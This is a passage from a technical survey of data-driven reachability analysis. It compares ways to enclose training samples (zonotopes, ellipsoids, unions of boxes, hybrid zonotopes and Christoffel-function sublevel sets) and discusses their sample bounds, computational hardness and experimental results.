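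Once computed, an ellipsoid is quicker to use than a zonotope, but it cannot be refined by adding generators. Kulmburg and colleagues computed large safe sets for a platoon of four vehicles, a system with eight state variables. Evaluating the controller took 0.5 milliseconds with the ellipsoid and 4.0 milliseconds with the zonotope, which had 20 generators and about a thousand times the volume. Although a safe set should be large and a coverage set should be tight, in both cases the extra generators let the zonotope follow a shape that the ellipsoid cannot.

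### What central symmetry costs

The diagonal band from the second section, { |x| ≤ 1, |u + x| ≤ 0.2 }, is a parallelogram with area 0.8. A zonotope with generators (1, −1) and (0, 0.2) represents it exactly. Generators along the principal directions give a rectangle with area 0.96, because those directions are perpendicular and the band's sides are not. The smallest ellipse around the band has area 1.26, which is π/2 times the band's. This ratio holds for every parallelogram, because a linear map can turn any parallelogram into a square and scales all areas by the same factor. The smallest ellipse around a square with side 2 is a circle of radius √2, so the areas are 2π and 4.

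The smallest ellipsoid around a parallelotope has 17 times the parallelotope's volume in dimension d = 6, 249 times in d = 10 and about 7,700 times in d = 15.

Zonotopes and ellipsoids are symmetric about their centers, so one that contains a sample also contains the sample's reflection through the center, whether or not there are data nearby. Any symmetric convex set around a triangle, for example, has at least twice the triangle's area. Data can fill a triangle, or its higher-dimensional counterpart, a simplex, when nonnegative inputs have a limited total, as when several motors draw power from the same battery. With ten such inputs, every symmetric convex set around the simplex has at least 252 times its volume.

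In return, fewer fresh samples fall outside these shapes than outside the hull. By the argument behind Efron's identity, the chance that a fresh sample falls outside equals the expected fraction of samples that would fall outside a shape fitted to all the others. A midpoint fit with directions fixed in advance has at most 2d such samples, one for each face, and the smallest ellipsoid has at most d(d+3)/2. For 1,000 independent samples in ten dimensions, the chance is at most 2% for the parallelotope and 6.5% for the ellipsoid. The hull has no comparable limit because every sample can be a vertex.

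### Intersections and constrained zonotopes

Intersecting two fitted sets removes some of the empty space. The midpoint fit to the five samples has area 20 and the upright box has area 25, but their intersection has area 16. J lies in the intersection exactly when it passes the test for each set, so the check does not need to compute the intersection.

Other calculations need the intersection as a single set, for example when the analyst clips a reachable set and computes further with the result. The intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, as with two overlapping discs, which intersect in a lens. *Sparse Spectrahedral Shadows for State Estimation and Reachability Analysis* notes that sums and convex hulls of ellipsoids are not ellipsoids in general either. The intersection of two axis-aligned boxes, however, is always a box or empty. Intersections of zonotopes are generally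 not zonotopes, but *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* (2021) computes them exactly with constrained zonotopes.

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose weights also have to satisfy given linear equations. The parallelogram from the first section, with centre (1.5, 1.5) and generators (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), enclosed the triangle of samples but had an empty corner at (3,3). Add a third generator equal to zero, and require

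α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = −1.

Since α₃ is at least −1, the sum α₁ + α₂ is at most 0. The corner (3,3) requires α₁ = α₂ = 1, so it is excluded, and the remaining set is exactly the triangle.

*Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) explains that sets of this form are exactly the bounded convex polytopes. (Hybrid zonotopes, which restrict some weights to −1 or 1, can also represent disconnected sets.) The linear containment test needs only a small change. The analyst looks for weights in D that vary linearly with J's weights and always satisfy the equations. A failed test again leaves containment unknown.

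Writing a convex hull as a constrained zonotope generally takes one generator per vertex, so the representation can again grow with N. Sums and intersections add more generators and constraints, so *Set-based state estimation for discrete-time constrained nonlinear systems* (2022) reduces their number during estimation. A reduced coverage set must stay inside the original, and *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) provides reductions that satisfy this requirement.

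## Unions of balls and boxes around the samples

A union of small cells can follow curved or scattered data more closely than a single convex set. The old controller u = x² from the section on hulls shows the difference. Suppose it left 21 samples, at x = −1, −0.9 and so on up to 1:

| Coverage set | Area | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| Four boxes, one for each quarter of the range of x | 1.00 | 0.44 |
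| 21 boxes of half-width 0.1, one around each sample | 0.64 | 0.14 |

At state 0, the 21 boxes contain only the actions from −0.1 to 0.11, while the hull contains those from 0 to 1. But containment is harder to check for a union of boxes than for the hull, and the number of cells needed to fill a region grows exponentially with its dimension.

### Placing the cells

The most direct construction puts a cell of the same size around every sample. Each point of the union is then within r of a sample if the cells are balls of radius r, and within r√d if they are boxes of half-width r. This bound on the covering radius follows from the construction, whereas for a hull or an ellipsoid it has to be calculated separately. Only the samples and r need to be stored.

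When there are many samples, grouping them into clusters and drawing one box around each cluster can take less computation. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) used such boxes to detect unfamiliar inputs to image classifiers. They recorded the outputs of neurons near the end of the network for every correctly classified training image, clustered the outputs within each class, and enclosed each cluster in the smallest possible box. Their monitor raises a warning if a new image's outputs lie outside every box for the predicted class. They increased the number of clusters one at a time until the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres fell by less than a set fraction, usually 7%.

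Building a box around m samples in d dimensions takes time proportional to dm, and testing whether a point lies in the box takes time proportional to d. New samples can only widen a box, so the engineer can process them one at a time. When Henzinger and colleagues used a laptop to process a dataset of handwritten digits, clustering took 159 seconds, building the boxes took 8 seconds, and checking 10,000 test images took 2 seconds.

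Tight boxes reject many ordinary inputs that fall just outside them. In one of the digit experiments, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false warnings. For a traffic-sign dataset with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the team used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

Henzinger and colleagues also tried balls and octagons. Balls were too coarse because each neuron has its own range of outputs. Octagons are boxes with additional limits on the sum and difference of each pair of coordinates. They took 121 seconds and boxes took 2, and boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs than octagons in one layer, with fewer false warnings. Octagons may suit state-action data better, since the band { |x| ≤ 1, |u + x| ≤ 0.2 } is an octagon, and even in 15 dimensions the shape has only 450 limits to check.

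Using too few clusters leaves empty space in the boxes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures this by dividing the smallest box around all N samples into N equal intervals per coordinate and computing the fraction of grid cells that the cluster boxes touch. In its example, five samples in the plane form two clusters, whose boxes touch 4 and 3 of the 25 grid cells, or 28% in total. This is higher than the 12.5% of the area that the boxes fill, because every partly covered cell is counted in full.

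Counting exactly takes a lot of computation in high dimensions when boxes overlap. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the counts of the individual boxes to get an upper bound, then subtract the counts of all pairwise overlaps to get a lower bound. In their tests the two bounds differed by less than 0.1%. They warn that very small clusters overfit. The box around a one-sample cluster, for example, has no volume and accepts only that sample.

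A grid can also serve as the coverage set itself if the engineer keeps every cell that contains a sample. The check is then simple and exact. The engineer lists the cells that a box-shaped reachable set touches and looks up whether each one is occupied. With cells 0.2 wide, a set 0.3 wide can touch three cells per coordinate, or 9 cells in two dimensions and 6,561 in eight. However, a grid covers the space around a sample unevenly, since a sample just inside a cell's wall covers that whole cell but nothing beyond the wall.

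### Small and large radii

With one cell per sample, the radius determines which gaps count as covered. For the samples (0,0), (2,1) and (1,2), balls of radius 0.5 are separate. The balls around (2,1) and (1,2) meet at a radius of 0.71, and the ball around (0,0) meets them at 1.12.

If the radius is too small, even a short reachable set will extend outside the union between samples. A connected reachable set must also fit inside one connected part of the union. The system may still jump from one part to another between time steps, since a discrete-time model doesn't describe the states in between. If the radius is too large, the union covers the gaps it was meant to exclude, and the error bound grows because points in the set can be farther from the nearest sample.

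In 2020 Knuth and colleagues published a method that chooses the radius and the error bound together. It begins with a single sample z̄. As before, L limits how fast the model's error f − g can change with distance in D (a Lipschitz constant). By the triangle inequality, the error at another pair z satisfies

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖f(z̄) − g(z̄)‖.

Replacing the distance with the covering radius b and the sample's error with the largest sample error, e, gives the bound ε = L·b + e used in the reachability loop.

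The method first computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's errors on the training samples. It places balls only around samples whose error is at most μ + aσ, where the engineer chooses a (3 to 8 in the experiments). A discarded sample can still lie in the ball of a neighbour, in which case its error counts towards e. Starting from r = μ + aσ, the method then repeats these steps:

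1. Form D from balls of radius r, estimate L on D and compute ε.
2. If L is 1 or more, stop and report failure.
3. If r is greater than ε, return r and D. Otherwise set r slightly above ε and start again.

Suppose L stays at 0.2, e stays at 0.1, and b equals r. At the starting radius r = 0.1, the bound is ε = 0.12, so the radius is too small. With increments of 0.001, the next radii are 0.121 and 0.1252. At r = 0.1252, the bound is 0.12504, which is less than the radius, so the method stops.

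The radii converge to e/(1 − L), which is 0.125 here. Since b is at most r, any r above this limit satisfies r > L·r + e ≥ ε. L must be below 1 so that increasing the radius increases the error bound by a smaller amount, and the ball eventually becomes larger than the bound.

If r exceeds ε, a single sample within r − ε of a pair z is enough to prove that the whole ball of radius ε around z lies in D. Otherwise, it might take several balls together to cover the ε-ball, which is much harder to check. The condition also matters for reachability analysis because the loop widens each reachable set by ε in every direction, so from the first step onwards no cell with r below ε can contain a reachable set by itself.

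The method returns the minimum radius, which leaves a margin r − ε of only 0.00016 in the example. If L is still 0.2 on the larger set, increasing r to 0.5 raises the bound ε to 0.2 and the margin to 0.3. Knuth and colleagues allow a larger r if the engineer re-estimates L.

### Tests of the bound

Knuth and colleagues' planner used a feedback law that, according to the model, returns the system to the plan in one step. Any remaining deviation is the model's error in that step, so the runs directly test ε. Such a law can exist only if the system has at least as many action variables as state variables.

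| System | Joint dimension | Training samples | ε | Worst deviation with D | Worst deviation without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 4 | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153 |
| Seven-joint arm | 14 | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The results come from 70, 100 and 25 simulated runs. For the quadrotor, the paper also gives the worst deviation as 0.011. The planner without D also skipped the check for a feedback law, so D does not account for the whole difference. However, that planner had the advantage of a second model trained on about a tenth more data, and the comparison used whichever model did better.

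The bound held in every run. It was at least twelve times the worst deviation for the quadrotor, but the worst deviation reached 93% of the bound in the two-dimensional system. In a further test, the arm had to move from below a table to above it. With 15,266 samples, the worst deviation in 20 runs was 0.107, and the bound was 0.111. The planner without D drove the arm into the table.

Staying near the data also made planning faster for the first two systems. Planning for the quadrotor took 100 seconds on average with D and 15 minutes without it. For the arm, the planner without D was faster, possibly because it exploited errors in the model.

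### Estimating L from samples

No finite set of samples gives a guaranteed upper limit on L, because the error can be steeper between samples. Knuth and colleagues estimate L statistically. They draw many batches of random pairs of points from D and record the steepest slope ‖h(z₁) − h(z₂)‖/‖z₁ − z₂‖ of the error h = f − g in each batch. According to extreme value theory, as the batches get larger, the distribution of these steepest slopes approaches one of three types. If it is the reverse Weibull distribution, which has an upper limit, that limit is the smallest valid L.

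The method fits this distribution to the recorded slopes and checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which rejects a distribution that differs too much from the data. It then adds a margin to the fitted limit so that the result exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, 0.975 in the experiments. The full planner needs three such constants. If the estimates are independent, all three exceed their true values with probability 0.975³, or about 0.93. A reachability proof for a given controller needs only the first constant.

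Estimating L is the weakest part of the method. The stated probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and passing the test shows only that the slopes are consistent with the distribution. The samples can also miss a small, steep region entirely. The two-dimensional test used 1,000 samples to estimate L in four joint dimensions. If D were a box, a region 5.6% as wide as D in each coordinate would have 1/100,000 of its volume, and there would be a 99% chance that 1,000 uniform samples all missed it. The estimate would then reflect only the slopes elsewhere.

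The method also assumes that the real system is deterministic. If noise gives two nearly identical state-action pairs different next states, the measured slope between them can be arbitrarily large. Expressing the action in smaller units can bring L below 1 because it increases the distances between state-action pairs, but a ball of the same radius then covers a smaller range of actions.

### A separate bound near each sample

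The bound ε uses the largest training error and the largest distance to a sample, even for pairs close to an accurate sample. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* replaces it with

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ minᵢ ( L‖z − zᵢ‖ + eᵢ ),

where eᵢ is the model's error at sample i. With L = 0.2, a pair at distance 0.2 from a sample with error 0.02 then has a bound of 0.06. At r = 0.5 in the earlier example, the uniform bound was 0.2.

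The 2021 method also removes the requirement for as many actions as state variables. Its controller makes nearby trajectories converge over time instead of returning to the plan in one step. The method verifies this convergence with a learned contraction metric, a measure of distance that varies with the state. The planner uses the error bound and the rate of convergence to compute how far the real system can drift from each candidate plan. Penalising steep changes in the error while training the dynamics model helps to keep L small.

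To choose r, the method links all pairs of samples at most r apart and finds the smallest r at which the links connect the whole dataset. Two balls overlap even when their centres are almost 2r apart, but that overlap is too thin to hold a reachable set. When the centres are r apart, the midpoint is r/2 inside both balls. The method then checks whether the convergence condition holds on D and reduces r if it doesn't. If the condition holds, the method increases r and keeps the value that leaves the most room after allowing for drift and feedback corrections. An engineer verifying a fixed controller could apply the same idea to r − ε.

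The paper compares this method with planners that use cruder bounds or ignore D. The table shows in how many runs the real system left the predicted tube around the plan:

| Error bound | Plan stays in D | Car, 50 runs | Planar quadrotor, 65 runs | Rope, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on distance to samples | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0, with no plan in 19 | no plan in any | 6 |
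| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Depends on distance to samples | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The largest training error failed as an error bound for the rope even inside D, because the model can be less accurate between samples than at any of them. In the last row, the bound based on L failed because L was valid only on D. A reachability proof therefore needs both the set and an error bound that accounts for the distance to the samples.

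### Checking a reachable set by splitting it

A box with centre c and half-width ρ lies in the cell of half-width r around a sample z if no coordinate of c differs from that of z by more than r − ρ. If the joint reachable set J is small, this test with the nearest sample may be all that is needed. A larger J can lie in the union without fitting into any single cell, so the analyst splits it:

1. Put J on a list of pieces.
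2. Take a piece from the list, enclose it in a box with centre c and half-width ρ, and find the sample z nearest to c, measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate.
3. If the distance from c to z is at most r − ρ, the piece is covered. Discard it.
4. If the distance is more than r, the centre itself is outside every cell. Stop and report that J is not covered.
5. If ρ is below a chosen limit ρ₀, stop and report "unknown". Otherwise halve the piece along its longest generator and put both halves on the list.

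J is covered if the list becomes empty. If every pair in J has a sample within r − m, for some margin m > 0, each piece passes once its half-width is at most m. An "unknown" result therefore means that the centre of the last piece is more than r − ρ₀ from every sample, and adding a sample there may be enough to decide whether J is covered.

With samples at 0 and 1 on a line, cells of half-width 0.52, and J = [0.2, 0.9], the algorithm first halves J at 0.55. The right half is covered, so the algorithm continues with the left half. After further splits at 0.375, 0.4625 and 0.50625, each of the five pieces lies in one of the two cells.

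If the cells have half-width 0.5, they meet at 0.5 and still cover J. But repeated halving never cuts J at 0.5, because that point is three sevenths of the way along it. Some piece therefore always straddles the boundary between the cells, and only the limit ρ₀ stops the algorithm. To avoid this, the cells need to overlap, or the analyst has to cut along their boundaries instead of at midpoints.

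Halving a generator g splits a zonotope with centre c into two, centred at c + g/2 and c − g/2, each with g/2 in place of g. This preserves the link between states and actions and produces fewer pieces than splitting each joint coordinate separately. The action is a function of the state, so J extends mainly in as many directions as there are state variables. For a quadrotor from Shen and Chou's swarm, halving J once in each of the 12 state directions gives 4,096 pieces, compared with 32,768 from halving all 15 joint coordinates.

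Splitting also lets the analyst use the separate error bounds. If sample i covers a piece whose farthest point is at distance s, the analyst can widen the next reachable set of that piece by L·s + eᵢ instead of ε. Following every piece separately would multiply the number of pieces at each step, so the analyst must occasionally enclose groups of them in larger sets.

For ball cells, the test compares r with the distance from the sample to the farthest corner of the piece. In 15 dimensions, a cube's corners are 3.9 times as far from its centre as its faces are, so even a cube centred on the sample fits inside the ball only if its half-width is at most 0.26r. Box cells avoid this problem, but they limit the covering radius to r only when distance is measured as the largest coordinate difference. If the engineer uses that limit, L must be defined for the same distance.

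### Why the exact check is hard

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can decide in general whether a union of boxes covers a given box. The proof translates logical formulas in disjunctive normal form into boxes. Such a formula joins terms with "or", and each term joins some variables or their negations with "and". Deciding whether such a formula is true for every assignment of its variables is a standard hard problem.

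Let the formula have d variables, and let J be the unit cube [0,1]ᵈ. Each term becomes a box. If the term requires a variable to be true, the box spans [½, 1] in that coordinate, and if it requires the variable to be false, [0, ½]. If the term does not mention the variable, the box spans [0, 1]. For example,

x₁ or (not x₁ and x₂) or (not x₂)

gives the boxes [½,1] × [0,1], [0,½] × [½,1] and [0,1] × [0,½]. Together they cover the unit square, and the formula is indeed always true. Without the last term, the square [0,½] × [0,½] would be uncovered, and the formula would be false when both variables are false.

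Halving the cube in each coordinate gives 2ᵈ smaller cubes, one for each assignment. A term's box contains a small cube if that cube's assignment makes the term true. Otherwise, the two share at most boundary points. The boxes therefore cover the whole cube exactly when every assignment makes some term true. An efficient containment check would give an efficient way to decide whether any such formula is always true.

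The boxes in this proof have different shapes, as cluster boxes do, but the problem is no easier with cells of equal size. We can place a sample for each term, with coordinate 1 for a variable that must be true, 0 for one that must be false, and ½ for one that the term doesn't mention. Cells of half-width ½ around these samples cover the same parts of the unit cube as the original boxes.

The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions. The walls of N boxes cut each coordinate axis into at most 2N + 1 intervals, so testing one point from each combination of intervals gives an exact answer after at most (2N + 1)ᵈ tests. Only boxes that touch J count toward N. With 20 such boxes, this takes at most 2.8 million tests in four dimensions, which a computer can do in seconds, but could take more than 10²⁴ in 15 dimensions.

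### Storing the union as a hybrid zonotope

A hybrid zonotope stores a union of polytopes as a single object. *Hybrid zonotopes* (Bird, Pangborn and colleagues, 2021) introduced this representation for systems that switch between different dynamics. A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope with additional binary weights, each either −1 or 1. Every combination of binary weights that satisfies the equations gives one polytope, so k binary weights can represent up to 2ᵏ polytopes.

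For example, let the centre be (0,0), with generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) for the continuous weights α₁ and α₂, and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the binary weights β₁ and β₂. This gives four boxes of half-width 0.2, around the points (±1, ±1). To remove the box around (1,1), add a third continuous weight with a generator of zero and require

β₁ + β₂ + 1 = α₃.

For β₁ = β₂ = 1, α₃ would have to be 3, which is not allowed. The other three boxes remain.

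Samples rarely lie on such a regular pattern. For N equal cells around arbitrary samples z₁, …, z_N, the set can be written as

{ β₁z₁ + … + β_N z_N + rα : β₁ + … + β_N = 1 },

with βᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and each of the d entries of α between −1 and 1. Exactly one βᵢ equals 1, and it selects the cell. For 1,000 cells in four dimensions, this takes 1,000 binary weights, four continuous ones and one equation.

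If the cells have different shapes, the analyst needs a general formula for unions. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (Glunt, Robbins and colleagues, 2025) gives one that adds a continuous weight, a binary weight and an equation for each set, plus one equation overall. For 1,000 boxes in four dimensions, the result has 5,000 continuous weights, 1,000 binary weights and 1,001 equations.

Intersecting two hybrid zonotopes keeps all their weights and equations and adds one equation per dimension, so the representation grows slowly and takes little computation to form. Checking whether the intersection is empty or contains a particular point is harder, because it requires searching for suitable binary weights. This is a mixed-integer feasibility problem, which is NP-complete, though Bird and colleagues point out that solvers often decide feasibility much faster than they find an optimum.

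To check that D contains J, rather than only overlaps it, Bird and colleagues suggest forming the complement of D, which is also a hybrid zonotope when restricted to a bounded region, and testing whether J intersects it. For box cells, the analyst can write this search directly. A point is outside a cell if it lies beyond at least one of the cell's 2d faces, so the search uses 2d binary variables per cell to record which, or 8,000 for 1,000 cells in four dimensions. The solver looks for the point of J that lies farthest beyond the cells. If that distance is zero or less, J is covered. Otherwise, the solver returns an uncovered pair.

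### Tighter relaxations

Mixed-integer solvers save work by first letting the binary weights take any value between their two allowed values, which turns the problem into a linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver fixes some binary weights and tries again. The relaxed set contains the convex hull of the original set, and Glunt and colleagues call a hybrid zonotope sharp if the relaxed set equals that hull. In the example with three boxes, the relaxation is exactly their convex hull. The closer the relaxation is to the hull, the fewer cases the solver usually has to examine.

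The union formula of Glunt and colleagues preserves sharpness, which an earlier formula did not. Intersections generally destroy sharpness. Glunt and colleagues can restore it by adding weights and equations, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of binary weights. In one example, a set derived from a small neural network had 5 binary weights, 21 continuous weights and 14 equations, and its relaxation filled the entire input region. The sharp version had 2,042 continuous weights and 1,792 equations. A smaller version, with 1,118 continuous weights and 504 equations, had a relaxation only 3.2% larger than the hull. Neither version would be feasible with 1,000 binary weights.

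The analyst may relax the search for an uncovered point but not the coverage set itself, since even the tightest relaxation of that set fills all the gaps between the cells. If the relaxed search finds no such point, J is covered. This seldom happens straight away, because a fractional choice among a cell's 2d faces hardly restricts the point. The solver then has to work through many combinations of faces.

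In *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes*, Robbins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compute reachable sets for systems with different linear dynamics in different regions. Their sets need less memory and have tighter relaxations than those from the earlier method of Bird and colleagues. They also present a fast heuristic for finding valid binary weights, which succeeded in up to 30 times as many cases as an existing heuristic of the same kind. Such a heuristic could quickly find an uncovered pair in a coverage check, but it is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, so a failed search would not prove that every pair is covered.

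The cells are convex, but the reachable set may be curved. Xie, Zhang and Alanwar (2025), in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes*, allow products and powers of the continuous weights, so each piece can be curved. Their example uses two binary weights to represent four separate obstacles with curved boundaries.

### How the number of cells grows

Boxes of half-width 0.1 are 0.2 wide, so five fit along each edge of the unit cube and 5ᵈ tile it. Halving their width multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. The last column gives the average number of uniformly random samples it takes until each of the wider boxes contains at least one:

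| d | Boxes of half-width 0.1 | Boxes of half-width 0.05 | Random samples needed for the wider boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 95 |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 100 million | 5.3 million |
| 12 | 244 million | 1 trillion | 4.9 billion |

Covering a region takes even more balls than boxes, because a ball has less volume than the box around it. In eight dimensions, a ball fills 1.6% of that box, so covering the unit cube with balls of radius 0.1 takes at least 24.6 million of them.

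The quadrotor dataset of Knuth and colleagues, for example, has 9 million samples spread over a 12-dimensional region with a volume of 15.9. For the balls to cover this region, their total volume must be at least 15.9, which requires a radius of at least 0.32. A ball of that radius around any sample includes the whole 0.31-radian range of each angle, so the union no longer shows which angles the samples cover well and which they cover poorly.

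Far fewer cells are enough if the data follow a few paths instead of filling a region. About 50 boxes of half-width 0.1 can cover a path of length 10 in any number of dimensions. The rope experiment in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* had 22 state variables and two actions, but 41,000 samples were enough because they all came from three demonstrated motions and small variations on them. The coverage set consisted of the points within 0.5 of a sample, so the planner could use only motions close to the demonstrations.

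## Polynomial sublevel sets

The engineer fits a polynomial that is small where samples are dense and large far from them, and uses one of its sublevel sets as the coverage set. Like a union of cells, this set can follow the shape of the data, but the storage it needs depends only on the polynomial's degree and the dimension, not on the number of samples.

### Building the function

The usual choice is the empirical inverse Christoffel function, which Devonport, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions*, compute as follows:

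1. Choose a degree k and list all monomials up to that degree in a vector v(z). For one state, one action and k = 2, this is v = (1, x, u, x², xu, u²). In general it has s = (d+k)!/(d! k!) entries.
2. Compute the moment matrix M = (1/N) Σ v(zᵢ)v(zᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Define C(z) = v(z)ᵀM⁻¹v(z), a polynomial of degree 2k.
4. Set the level γ to the largest value of C at any sample.

The average of C over the samples is always s. C can also be defined equivalently by taking 1/C(z) to be the smallest average of p(zᵢ)² over the samples, among all polynomials p of degree at most k with p(z) = 1. If z is far from the samples, some p is 1 at z and close to zero at every sample, so 1/C(z) is tiny and C(z) is large. No such p exists when samples surround z, so C(z) is small there.

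For k = 1, the formula reduces to one plus the squared whitened distance from z to the sample mean, so the sublevel set is the covariance ellipsoid.

A higher degree can separate clusters. Take the four samples −3, −2, 2 and 3 on a line. Their average square is 6.5, and for k = 2 the function works out as

C(z) = 1 + z²/6.5 + (z² − 6.5)²/6.25.

It equals 2.62 at ±2, 3.38 at ±3 and 7.76 at 0, so a level of 3.38 excludes the middle of the gap.

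| k | Level γ | Sublevel set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | [−3, 3] |
| 2 | 3.38 | [−3, −1.74] and [1.74, 3] |
| 3 | 4.00 | [−3, −2] and [2, 3] |

The last row looks ideal because it has as many monomials as samples, which makes C equal N at every sample wherever the samples lie. With so few samples per monomial, new data often fall outside the set.

Higher degrees also follow bends. Suppose the old controller u = x² ran with random variation of up to 0.1 either way, in states spread evenly over [−1, 1]. With very many samples, the sets contain these actions at state 0:

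| Set | Actions at state 0 |
|---|---|
| Data | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Sublevel set, k = 2 | −0.28 to 0.36 |
| Convex hull | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| Sublevel set, k = 1 | −0.60 to 1.26 |

The set for k = 2 is still much wider than the data because the level depends on the sample with the largest C. C averages 6 but reaches 42 at the ends of the curve, near (±1, 1.1), and the level needed to include those ends also applies at state 0.

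Without the random variation, M would have no inverse for k = 2, because the polynomial u − x² would be zero at every sample. M also has no inverse if N is less than s. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an extended version of the method that adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to M, so that an inverse always exists. But the set then depends on the units of measurement, which otherwise make no difference.

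One of Shen and Chou's quadrotors has d = 15, which gives 136 monomials for k = 2 and 3,876 for k = 4. Storing M⁻¹ takes 9,316 numbers for k = 2 and 7.5 million for k = 4.

### The sample bound

Devonport and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set misses at most a share ε of the distribution that the samples came from if

N ≥ (5/ε) · ( ln(4/δ) + m ln(40/ε) ), where m = (d+2k)!/(d! (2k)!).

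Here ε is a probability, not the model's prediction error. The number of coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k is m, which is also an upper bound on the VC dimension of the sublevel sets. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that these sets can split into inside and outside in every possible way. The more flexible the sets are, the more samples are needed to rule out a set that contains all the samples by chance.

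The logarithm is natural: with it, the formula reproduces the 156,626 samples that the paper gives for d = 2, k = 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the requirement is:

| d | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,284 | 23,996 | 110,896 |
| 8 | 30,680 | 331,488 | 8.6 million |
| 15 | 91,510 | 2.6 million | 328 million |

These sample counts are far higher than necessary. *DaDRA* (Mejia, Devonport and Arcak, 2021), a Python library that implements the method, also offers the smallest enclosing ellipsoid, with a sample bound based on the ellipsoid's d(d+3)/2 parameters. For d = 8, that bound requires 1,538 samples, a twentieth of the number for k = 1.

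Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, doubt the theorem and restate it as a conjecture because the same samples determine both C and γ, so the two are not independent. But VC bounds hold for all sets in a class at once, which *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) calls "uniform evaluation of hypotheses". They therefore also hold for a set chosen after looking at the data, so the objection does not invalidate the theorem.

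Tebjou and colleagues avoid the issue by computing M from one part of the data and γ from the rest, a form of conformal calibration. With N samples in the second part, the missed share is at most 1 − δ^(1/N) with probability 1 − δ, regardless of d and k. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 90 calibration samples are enough. The first part still needs at least s samples for M to be invertible, and a tight set usually takes many more.

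The extended version by Devonport and colleagues reduces the number of samples differently, by fixing γ in advance and drawing samples in batches until a bound computed from the data falls to ε. In three tests with ε = 0.1, this took 6,000 to 11,000 samples, compared with 14,587 to 70,307 for the original bound. The suggested level is m/ε, but since C averages s, Markov's inequality already justifies the lower level s/ε. For d = 2, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 660 instead of 2,310.

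### From reachable sets to training coverage

All these papers estimate reachable sets. Their samples are states that a simulated system reached from random starting points, and the sublevel set represents all the states it could reach. To build a coverage set the same way, one replaces those states with the state-action pairs used to train the model. The formulas stay the same, but the consequences of an error are reversed, because overestimating a reachable set only makes the analysis more conservative, while overestimating a coverage set includes state-action pairs that the training data doesn't support.

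The dangerous error for a reachable set is leaving out points, but for a coverage set it is including regions without data that the model's error bound doesn't account for. The bounds on the missed share limit how much a set leaves out, not how much of these regions it includes.

Tebjou and colleagues measured both errors on a reachable set made of four separate squares. The table gives the share of points outside the squares that the estimate wrongly included:

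| k | 8,000 samples for M, 2,000 for γ | 800 samples for M, 200 for γ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49.5% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| 15 | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| 18 | 7.2% | 12.4% |

With 99% confidence, the estimates in the first column miss at most 0.23% of the distribution and those in the second at most 2.3%. That guarantee is the same for k = 6 as for k = 18, although the set for k = 6 includes nearly half of the empty space. For k = 6 and k = 10, more data made the set looser, probably because the largest of 2,000 values of C is usually higher than the largest of 200.

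In the original experiments, Devonport and colleagues used a high-degree polynomial (k = 10) on samples from a simulated Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables. The resulting set followed the curved outline of the samples and excluded a hole in the middle. About one of 46,052 fresh samples fell outside the set, although the bound allowed 5%. The computation took 39 minutes on a laptop and 41 seconds on a machine with 96 cores. In a traffic model, the reachable densities on the last two stretches of road formed a slanted parallelogram, which the polynomial followed more closely than the smallest axis-aligned box did.

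For a quadrotor with six state variables, only the horizontal position and altitude were needed. Fitting the polynomial to those two coordinates reduced the required number of samples from 2,009,600 to 32,292, but a coverage check can't leave out variables in this way.

Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later reported a less favourable result in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*. They tested a Duffing oscillator with different parameters, whose reachable set breaks up into thin filaments, and tried every k from 1 to 20 on data from a million runs. The best value, k = 11, still gave a set 2.6 times as large as the true one. Above k = 14, the polynomial began to oscillate and the fit got steadily worse. Raising the degree therefore does not remove the need to check how much empty space the set contains.

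The bounds also assume independent samples, so it is safer to treat whole runs as the unit, as with the hull.

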